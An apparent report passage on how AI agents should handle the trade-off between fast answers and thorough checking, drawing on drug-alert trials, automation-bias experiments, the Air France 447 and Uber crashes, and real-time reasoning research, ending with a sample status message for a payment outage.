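A daily spending limit on checks causes trouble when many people need help at once. If each check costs 10 cents and the limit is $1,000, the agent can check 10,000 answers a day. If an emergency doubles the number of questions to 20,000, half the answers go out unchecked. The manager who set the limit may have considered only ordinary days.

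In all three cases, the operator sees the benefits of faster answers at once, because logs record every second of waiting, but it may not learn of an error until days later, if anyone reports it. If the operator sells the tool to other companies, those companies bear most of the losses from errors. The online shop has a better reason to measure both waiting times and errors, because it loses the sales itself.

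### The case for faster defaults

A slower default makes everyone wait, including people whose questions don't need the extra reasoning. Suppose reasoning adds 55 seconds to each of 1,000 answers and prevents 15 mistakes. Together, users wait about 15 more hours, or about an hour for each mistake avoided. That wait is worthwhile if a typical mistake would bring down a payment service, but not if it would only produce a dull slogan.

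Extra reasoning sometimes adds nothing, as with Claude Haiku 5.5 above low effort in the laboratory task. OpenAI had been sending conversations with people in distress to reasoning models. According to its *Model Release Notes* for October 2025, an updated GPT-5 Instant did just as well on these conversations, so the company began sending some of them to Instant to help people sooner.

New fast models can be more accurate than the ones they replace. In August 2026, OpenAI began giving free users a newer default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in an internal test on medical, legal and financial questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The test doesn't show how many of the remaining errors longer reasoning would have prevented.

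Speed can matter more than depth, and Penda chose a faster model for its clinicians for that reason. Shorter reasoning also reduces the load on shared servers in an emergency.

The main argument against a fast default is that users who get a quick answer can't tell whether a longer check would have changed it, so they have no reason to ask for one. Users do notice when an answer is too slow, and they can then lower the effort or press a button. Software could help by showing which checks the agent ran and which it skipped.

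An engineer handling an outage at 2 a.m. is unlikely to open a settings menu, so her employer should choose the reasoning effort beforehand, using tests on past incidents. The employer should also set that level explicitly, because the supplier's default may change. An engineer using Claude Code's default setting, for example, would have had less reasoning behind the answers she received in March 2026 than in February. Anthropic says its changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software uses its models.

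## What do people do when the system is silent or blocks them?

People often work around a system that holds them up, and they are more likely to miss a problem when a system that usually warns them stays silent. Operators have to balance these dangers, because more warnings and stricter checks give people a reason to ignore or avoid the system, but people may take the silence left by fewer warnings to mean that all is well. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and aviation, and much of it predates today's AI models.

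### A drug warning that delayed treatment

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) describes a test at two Philadelphia hospitals of a strict warning against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Clinicians ignore many computer warnings, so the researchers made this one hard to ignore. The system blocked the order for the second drug unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a certain type of pneumonia.

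The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to this block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to point out the risk. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the block group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the usual-practice group that would have triggered an alert.

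The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. These four were about one in 13 of the 52 patients involved in this group's alerts.

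The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these delays, although the patients' records showed no infections or blood clots that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians.

The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because it counted every clinician who did not order the drug again as a success, whether the original order was dangerous or necessary. The researchers found the delays only because they checked for them every month. They could not tell whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

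The harm occurred because a patient whose order the system refused got no drug until somebody acted. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, later had pharmacists call clinicians who ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the two together, sometimes for good reason. By calling, the pharmacist starts the conversation about whether a patient needs both, which the block left to a busy clinician.

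### How people get past a check

Strom and Schinnar suggest that the block's effect was wearing off over time. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. False excuses can't explain much of the decline, because clinicians cited pneumonia in response to only seven alerts in the whole trial.

Clinicians can dismiss a weaker warning. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those decisions may have been right, since many alerts are irrelevant to the patient.

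Warnings can still help. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 84% reported better prescribing, but only 8 of the 13 randomized trials did. Drug-interaction alerts, like the one in Philadelphia, improved prescribing in five of the ten studies where the reviewers could isolate their effect. Eleven studies measured patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies fell short of the reviewers' quality standards, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

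People can also skip a check. Many hospitals ask nurses to scan a barcode before giving a medicine, so that a computer can confirm it is the right one for the patient. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a study of four Dutch hospitals, defines a *workaround* as an informal, temporary way of handling exceptions to normal procedure. According to the review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, one example is giving a medicine without checking the patient's wristband because the check takes too long.

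*Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration* gives an idea of how risky skipping scans can be. After a hospital introduced scanning and automated dispensing, the share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8%, and the share with a potentially harmful error fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. But nurses did not scan every medicine, and the error rate was 13.0% for scanned medicines and 19.5% for unscanned ones, which accounted for all the potentially harmful errors.

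Those rates imply that about four in ten doses went unscanned under the hospital's verify-first policy. The scan may not account for the whole difference, because the unscanned medicines may have been harder to give correctly.

An engineer could do the same in an outage if the shop's software refused any change to the payment service until an agent had checked it. With direct access to the servers, the engineer might make the change by hand, with no check and perhaps no record. A quick official override would at least record the change, and the shop could see how often people needed the override and why.

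### Events people miss when the computer gives no prompt

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on silence in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarizes it, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a basic flight simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

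| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Yet the aid improved the overall score because it helped with so many other events.

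The aid raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on events it announced correctly and lowered it by about 38 on events it missed. If those were its only effects, it would do more harm than good once it missed more than a quarter of events. But this calculation counts every event equally. An aid that missed only the rarest and most dangerous events could raise the average success rate and still make a disaster more likely.

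The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Some worked in pairs. Some learned that they must verify every instruction, and others also learned about the two kinds of mistake people make with such aids. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with each instruction. None of these remedies reduced how many unannounced events the students missed. The label could hardly have helped with those events, since it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. Learning about the mistakes did make students less likely to follow a wrong instruction.

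These were students earning course credit, and a missed gauge in a laboratory has no consequences. Professionals may be more careful, but they too sometimes rely too much on computers. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later said that such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

### When silence is evidence

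People can miss an unannounced problem without being careless. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced errors by some readers of the mammograms on some cases but increased errors by other readers, and it could do so even when readers said they distrusted it.

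Alberdi and colleagues suggest several explanations. Dismissing false marks takes time, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader may also become less cautious about a borderline area if the software hasn't marked it. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention, so readers were not supposed to treat a missing mark as a sign that an area was healthy.

But silence from a good tool is evidence. Suppose 10% of changes to a service cause a fault, and an agent warns about 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the harmless ones. If the agent has finished checking and given no warning, the chance of a fault is

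(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

An engineer who sees no warning would be right to worry less if the agent has finished its check. If it hasn't, its silence means nothing and the chance of a fault is still 10%. Suppose the check is unfinished in a fifth of cases and the screen looks the same either way. When she sees no warning, the chance of a fault is then about 3.3%, nearly three times what she would calculate by assuming the check was complete. AI Consult's green check mark removes this uncertainty.

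### Newer evidence from medical scans

Recent experiments with AI mostly test how people respond to wrong answers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 63% with or without AI.

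People can also be more skeptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied mammograms that two readers assess in turn. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from an AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

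Neither study shows what people do when an AI gives no answer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) comes closer by calculating what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that an AI had cleared. The AI cleared 223 cases that turned out to be cancer. Radiologists had also missed 82 of these, but they had caught the other 141, which would go undetected under this policy.

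Radiologists might recover some of that loss. The AI kept for review 66 cancers that they had originally missed. If they caught between 10% and 70% of these the second time, the net number of extra missed cancers would fall from 141 to between 134 and 95. This calculation assumes that nobody looks at cleared images. Radiologists who still glanced at them would catch some of the 141, though perhaps fewer than if they had never seen the AI's result.

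### Air France 447 and the stall warning that stopped

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. One of the two copilots then pulled the nose up too far. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

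The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the plane was still stalled.

The stall warning stopped because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. The warning depends on the angle at which air meets the wings, and the sensors need enough airflow to measure that angle reliably. So if all the measured speeds were below 60 knots, the system treated the angle as invalid and turned the warning off. In this case, the speeds were that low partly because the stall was so severe.

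For the rest of the flight, the warning came and went. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings could become valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The investigators concluded that this on-and-off pattern may have made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation, though by then it was doubtless too late to recover. They attributed the accident to a chain of events that included the blocked tubes, the copilots' handling of the plane and their failure to recognize the stall. According to Flying, almost all the events in the chain involved the crew's training and expectations. The investigators also recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

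The recordings show what the pilot did when the stall warning restarted but not why, so we can only infer that the pilots took the silence as proof that they were no longer stalling. The silence also cannot explain how the stall began or why the crew failed to respond to the 54-second warning. The investigators noted that other crews had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false.

With no usable angle reading, the stall warning system stayed silent, just as it would in normal flight. That was a design fault, though its effect on the crew is less clear. A separate signal that the stall warning was unavailable would have distinguished the two situations, but a crew already facing many messages might have missed it.

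### Uber's test car and one second without an alert

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

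| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her was no longer possible, and a one-second pause began without an alert |
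| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver took the steering wheel |

Uber used the pause, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over. But the system gave her no signal that the pause had begun, so she had to notice the danger herself.

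Her phone was streaming a video throughout the trip, and she was looking down until about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road and the driving system. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision, and failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works.

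An alert at the start of the pause would probably not have prevented the crash, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph even with full braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. The alert would also have reached the driver just 0.2 seconds before she looked up on her own.

Braking at once might have made the impact less severe, but the software had other limits. It could increase braking force only gradually, and it would not brake hard at all unless hard braking could prevent the collision. A rough calculation suggests that braking without the pause, at the rate the software then allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster increase in braking that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

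The earlier silence may have done more harm. The system tracked the woman for over four seconds before it detected an emergency. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was crossing. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond. An alert during that time might have given this driver a chance to respond, but the NTSB did not test that. A car that sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify might also have sounded alerts constantly.

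It is also unclear how much the car's silence encouraged the driver to look away. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but she had placed the phone beside her at the start of the trip and had chosen to break a company rule. A few months earlier, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice that she wasn't watching.

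After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software recognized the woman as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The earlier braking came mainly from better recognition, which made the check unnecessary. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.

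### Does it help if an agent can say it is still checking?

A "still checking" message can stop people from mistaking an unfinished check for good news, but none of these studies tested one. It would probably help most with agents that monitor a service in the background. As with the aid in Skitka's experiment, people don't know when to expect a warning from these agents and may stop looking for problems themselves. A visible status could show when the last check finished and which systems the agent can't read.

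Someone who has asked an agent a question, by contrast, knows that an answer is due, so an empty window is unlikely to convince the engineer in the payment outage that all is well. A gap in an answer is more likely to mislead her. If she asks about three changes and the agent discusses only two, she may assume that it has cleared the third. The agent should say that it hasn't checked that one.

The Air France accident suggests a rule for warnings an agent has already given. If the agent warns that a database is failing and then loses access to the database's logs, it should keep the warning visible and add that it can no longer tell whether the database is working.

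The message also has to arrive while somebody can use it. Nobody could have read and acted on one during Uber's one-second pause. In an outage people have time to read it, but it could make them wait too long. An engineer who would have opened the logs herself at 2:08 might see that the agent is still checking and leave the work to it. Skitka's finding about responsibility makes this plausible, though it is only a correlation. If the message named what the agent was examining, the engineer could at least look at something else.

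If a system also blocks people from acting, explaining the delay may not be enough. The system in Philadelphia told clinicians why it had refused their order and whom to call, but four patients still got their treatment late. An operator that lets an agent block urgent actions should make somebody responsible for following up each block. For example, if an agent holds up an engineer's change for two minutes, the software could page a second engineer who has the authority to approve it.

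## Can an agent say something useful before it has finished checking?

An agent can usually say something useful before it has finished checking. It can report what it has established so far, suggest a safe step in the meantime, or say when it will give its next update. In simulations, agents that act on partial reasoning do much better under time pressure than agents that finish thinking first. The main danger is that people will treat a provisional answer as final, so the agent has to make clear which parts are guesses and which it has confirmed.

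### One model plans while another acts

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) introduced AgileThinker, a system that runs two language models at once. They tested it in three games that keep moving while the models think. In Freeway the player crosses a busy road, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares food with a partner. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by the end of a step, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

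AgileThinker works as follows:

1. The planning model reads the state of the game and starts reasoning about a series of moves. It keeps going through several steps of the game, ignoring the deadlines.
2. Shortly before each step ends, the reactive model reads the latest state and whatever the planning model has written so far.
3. The reactive model chooses one move before the deadline, while the planning model continues.

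In one game of Snake, a quick, reactive model working alone headed for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. A reasoning model working alone identified the trap, but it was still analyzing an earlier position when it had to move. In AgileThinker, the reactive model read the unfinished warning about the trap and steered toward a safer apple.

Wen and colleagues scored the agents from 0 to 1. As the games got harder, the quick model's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. When they shortened each step from 32,000 tokens of model output to 4,000, the reasoning model fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker from 0.90 to 0.58. A test with a real clock gave a similar picture:

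| Agent | Score in Freeway | Score in Snake | Score in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model alone | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Reasoning model alone | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Both together (AgileThinker) | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Each step in that test lasted six minutes, however. The engineer in the payment outage gave up after four.

A half-finished chain of reasoning has to be turned into a decision before an agent can use it, and that takes time too. When Wen and colleagues cut a reasoning model off at the deadline, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the quick, reactive model. The reactive model did badly with only 500 tokens per step and best with about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games. Using the two models together still beat using either alone, even with rough token limits.

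The method also requires access to the planning model's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't provide, so Wen and colleagues relied mainly on DeepSeek's models.

### Training a model to decide when to act

AgileThinker's designers fix the split between planning and acting in advance. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide for itself when to stop thinking. It practiced Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game, with three changes to the usual training:

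- The game kept moving while the model reasoned.
- The model received each new state of the game as it occurred, even in the middle of its reasoning.
- Steps began at 1,600 tokens and gradually became shorter, reaching 50 tokens in the hardest version.

With steps of 100 tokens in Snake, a model trained in a game that waits for it to finish reasoning earned 3% of the possible reward. Training in a moving game raised this to 54%, also giving the model new game states as it reasoned raised it to 57%, and gradually shortening the steps raised it to 90%. With steps of 200 tokens, the new states made the biggest difference of the changes that followed the switch to a moving game, raising the reward from 56% to 94%. A model that reasons for longer has more to gain from updates along the way. Likewise, an agent diagnosing an outage should learn that the engineer has started undoing a release as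 soon as it happens, not when the agent delivers its answer.

Schneider and colleagues also counted how each model lost. These figures come from a version of Frogger that the models had not practiced:

| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Lost by a wrong move | Lost by not moving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a game that waits | 400 | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% |
| In a game that waits | 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
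| Forced to move every step | 400 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Forced to move every step | 50 | 24.2% | 75.8% | 0% |
| All three changes | 400 | 94.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| All three changes | 50 | 69.3% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The model trained in a game that paused while it thought never made a wrong move, but at the fastest speed it answered too late and lost every game. Forcing a model to answer by the deadline prevented these delays but led to mistakes. The model trained to choose when to answer still had some delays and made some mistakes, but it won far more often. With 400 tokens per step, the forced model did slightly better, so the extra training helped only when time was short.

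On unpracticed tasks, averaged over all speeds, agents given the new training earned 55 percentage points more of the possible reward than the best method without real-time training. AgileThinker earned 18% on those tasks. But Schneider and colleagues built their version of AgileThinker on the small model trained in a game that waits, and their longest step was a tenth as long as the shortest one Wen and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that AgileThinker would fail with stronger models and more time.

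The experiment covers one small model in two simple games. Gradually speeding up the games also requires control of the clock, which nobody has in a real outage. An operator could perhaps train an agent on recordings of past outages, replayed at increasing speed.

### Act first, correct later

An agent can also act on an earlier plan and check it while carrying it out. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, tested this in simulated fires, floods and storms, where an agent must rescue objects of different value. They advanced the simulation by the time each model took to decide. In the fires, this delay reduced the share of value saved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71% to 18%.

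In their system, a language model lists several objects to rescue, in order, and the agent starts on the first. While the agent moves, another model checks whether the current action still makes sense and sends a correction only if it doesn't. The system also measures how outdated the plan has become:

*staleness* = *λ*ₜ*S*ₜ + *λ*ₐ*S*ₐ + *λ*ₒ*S*ₒ + *λ*ₕ*S*ₕ

The four *S* terms measure the time since the plan was made, how far the agent has moved, changes in the objects, and changes in the hazard. Each *λ* is a weight. When the total reaches 0.6, the system discards the plan and makes a new one. An agent could apply a similar rule to a provisional diagnosis and withdraw it when the logs have changed enough.

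Across the three hazards, the full system saved 44% of the value, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language-model agent. Most of the gain came from planning several moves ahead, which saved 40% without the background check. The ordinary agent used GPT-3.5, and training that model on 1,000 examples raised the share saved from 25% to 35%. The full system used a version trained this way, so the fairer comparison is probably 44% with 35%.

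Acting first suits tasks in which the agent can easily change direction. A rescue agent that heads for the wrong object can turn around, but an engineer who starts a five-minute undo based on an agent's first guess can't change course until the undo finishes.

### What to tell someone who is waiting

Deployed agents differ widely in what they report as they work. According to *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), the coding tool Cursor is nearly silent until it finishes, Manus describes every step, and Perplexity shows its plan but not its intermediate results.

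Kirmayr and colleagues compared silence with updates in a car simulator. Forty-five employees of a car company asked a voice assistant to plan routes, which took it 26 or 45 seconds. One version displayed "I am planning..." and then said nothing until it had the full answer. The other announced a step or a result every five seconds, such as finding a contact's address. Both versions took equally long, but on a seven-point scale people rated the one with updates about 1.2 points faster. They also found it less frustrating and trusted it slightly more.

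The assistant followed a script and the study measured only ratings, so the extra trust didn't reflect better answers. In an emergency, updates could make people trust an agent more than they should. Kirmayr and colleagues also didn't test bare signals such as "working on it". In the virtual-reality study described earlier, fillers like these made replies seem faster but did not significantly improve ratings of competence.

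People also want to know how long they will have to wait. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Those who stayed to watch often felt they were wasting time, and those who left lost track of the work. Models are poor at estimating their own speed, so the estimate should come from a record of earlier checks. An agent can more easily promise when it will give its next update than when it will finish, because it can give an update whatever it has found.

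Partial results can let a person stop a mistake early. Pu and colleagues interviewed someone who noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants spent less total time when they confirmed an agent's work at intermediate points than when they checked it only at the end. They saved the most time when the agent went wrong early, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

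Showing everything works less well. Most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed found the agent's running record hard to understand. One was watching for the end of a run and still missed it. Another couldn't judge the work and said, "I basically trust it." The researchers then built a side panel that lists the agent's decisions and answers questions about the task without interrupting the agent. In a test with 16 people, the panel helped them stay focused and notice gaps in their instructions, but also increased their mental workload. An engineer handling an outage has little attention to spare, so the agent should probably show only what could change her next action.

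She may also be working in another window. *Sidekick* (2026) describes a system that signals an agent's status in the background and summarizes its completed actions when the user returns. Thirty people multitasked better with it than with text updates. In *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026), one model keeps talking to the user while a slower one works, and the training examples include questions about progress, changed instructions and cancellations. With this design, an engineer could tell the agent at 2:08 that she had already ruled out the payment release, without waiting for it to finish.

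### Do graded warnings help?

A graded alarm, which has several levels such as "possible" and "probable" instead of just on and off, lets a system report a suspicion early without presenting it as fact. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that research has shown three-stage alarms can reduce some of the problems of two-state alarms, because the extra information helps people decide how to respond.

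*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes research by Paterno and colleagues that used data from 2004. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug-interaction warnings where the system graded warnings by severity, but only 34% where it didn't. Grading may not explain the whole difference, since the hospitals could have differed in other ways. The 100% rate may also mean that clinicians weren't able to refuse those warnings.

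Tests of graded alerts in vehicles have produced mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a driving simulator study in which graded alerts led to fewer inappropriate reactions to unnecessary warnings, and to more trust, than single-stage alerts did. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, which reports an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts, found that three alert levels were no better than two.

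One reason could be that an extra alarm level helps only if people respond to it differently. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), which models alarms in business processes, found that several levels sometimes beat the best single alarm, depending on the cost of each response and of a false alarm.

Suppose an agent suspects the payment release and needs three more minutes to be sure. At $2,000 a minute, undoing the release now saves $6,000 if the suspicion is right. If it is wrong, the five-minute undo keeps the engineer from starting the correct fix for two minutes after the check ends, which costs $4,000. With *p* as the probability that the release is the cause, she should start the undo if

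6,000*p* > 4,000(1 − *p*)

or whenever *p* is above 40%. Below that, she can still read the release's error logs while she waits. Two levels of suspicion are enough for this decision, and a third would tell her nothing she could use. The agent could then replace vague words like "possible" with the action each level supports.

### Showing, blurring or hiding doubtful content

Labels help only if people respond to them sensibly. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested this with 148 IBM employees, who read short AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Participants could check Wikipedia before judging whether a statement about the person was correct.

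| Treatment of doubtful facts | Correct judgments | Tasks in which people opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78% | 58% |
| Highlighted as doubtful | 66% | 37% |
| Left unmarked, with reliable facts highlighted | 78% | 60% |
| Removed, leaving a visible gap | 86% | 59% |
| Replaced with vaguer wording | 90% | 56% |

People did significantly better when the doubtful facts were stated vaguely or left out than when they were highlighted. The difference between highlighted and unmarked text was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that highlighting does harm, but it gives no sign that it helped. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia were not significant either, so readers who see a doubt don't necessarily check it.

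Hiding had an unfair advantage because human reviewers had already identified the false facts. Every removal therefore made the text more accurate, whereas a real agent would sometimes hide a correct suspicion. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight, and the study's participants were not under time pressure.

The vaguer wording may still suit an outage. In the biographies, a false claim that someone moved to Paris in 1950 might be changed to say that they moved to another country in the 1950s. An agent that isn't sure which setting failed could similarly give a partial diagnosis, much as Diviner does, and report only that requests are not reaching the payment servers.

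### Will people treat a provisional answer as final?

Experiments in psychology give good reason to worry that an engineer will give an agent's early guess too much weight. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes people who watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. This pull toward a starting value is called *anchoring*. An agent's guess, unlike the wheel's number, is real evidence, so it should influence the engineer, but anchoring may lead her to look less carefully at the other changes.

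A correction may not fully undo the first claim. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation. So if an agent blames the payment release and then clears it, "The release is fine, and requests are stopping at the traffic setting" is a stronger correction than "It isn't the release", because it gives the engineer another explanation.

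Hospitals have long used provisional answers. At night, a trainee radiologist often writes a preliminary report so that doctors can treat the patient, and a senior radiologist reviews it later. *CT in Adults* (Wu, McInnes and colleagues, 2014) pooled 58 studies that compared two readings of the same CT scans, some of them preliminary reports by trainees. The readings differed in about 8% of cases, including about 2% with major differences. At that rate, around 20 of every 1,000 patients would need someone to act on a serious revision. Without preliminary reports, all 1,000 would have to wait for the senior radiologist, including those with a bleed that needs immediate surgery.

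These rates may make first readings look better than they are. Major differences were much more common, at about 12%, when the second reader could not see the first report. This could be because seeing the first report anchors the second reader, although the studies also differed in other ways and the estimate is imprecise. A second reader who wants to catch errors should therefore look at the scan before reading the report.

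The radiology system also depends on someone passing on the revision, because a corrected report doesn't help a patient who has gone home unless someone calls. An agent that withdraws a diagnosis should likewise notify the engineer who received it, instead of only editing the text in its window.

People sometimes overrule a machine's first opinion. In the mammogram study described earlier, second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion from an AI than from a colleague.

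Even if people do treat a provisional answer as final, it can be better than silence. In the earlier outage example, acting on the agent's first answer has an expected cost of $12,000, and waiting two minutes for the checked one costs $9,600. If the agent stays silent and the engineer acts on her own guess after 90 seconds, the expected cost is $19,000. Let *a* be the chance that she acts on the provisional answer immediately, and *b* the chance that she would act alone if the agent stayed silent. If she otherwise waits, the provisional answer is better when

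2,400*a* < 9,400*b*

Even if she always treats it as final (*a* = 1), the agent should speak as long as *b* is above about 26%. The engineer in the payment outage did stop waiting. Silence could be the better choice with an engineer who is calmer or guesses more accurately.

An agent may also be biased toward its own first answer. Riddell and colleagues found that settling on one explanation too early was among the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis. It therefore seems sensible to have a separate model do the remaining checks without seeing the first answer.

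### A message for the payment outage

At 2:08, two minutes after the engineer's question, the agent could send this:

> Payments have been failing since 2:04, and no requests have reached the payment servers since then. The cause is not confirmed. I suspect tonight's change to the traffic setting because the timing fits, but I have not tested it. I am still checking whether requests get through with the old setting, and I have not yet checked the third change. It is safe to switch customers to the backup payment provider now, which takes two minutes and can be reversed. I recommend not undoing the payment release yet, because that would block other changes for five minutes. I will send another update at 2:10, even if I have not finished.

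If the engineer followed this advice, customers could pay again at 2:10, even if the suspicion was wrong. The message also gives her a reason not to start the undo that delayed her by five minutes in the original scene.

The known part contains only what the agent has measured, so a later correction shouldn't have to retract it. The agent gives the reason for its suspicion so that the engineer can weigh it against what she knows. She might remember that a colleague reversed the traffic change at midnight. Naming the unchecked change keeps her from assuming that the agent has cleared it. The message doesn't state the agent's confidence as a percentage, because agents tend to overrate their accuracy. An operator who had compared an agent's past estimates with the results could add one.

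This format is a proposal based on the evidence above, and engineers would need to test it. They could replay past outages with and without such messages and measure how often people take the safe step and how often they act on the suspicion too early.

### When silence is better

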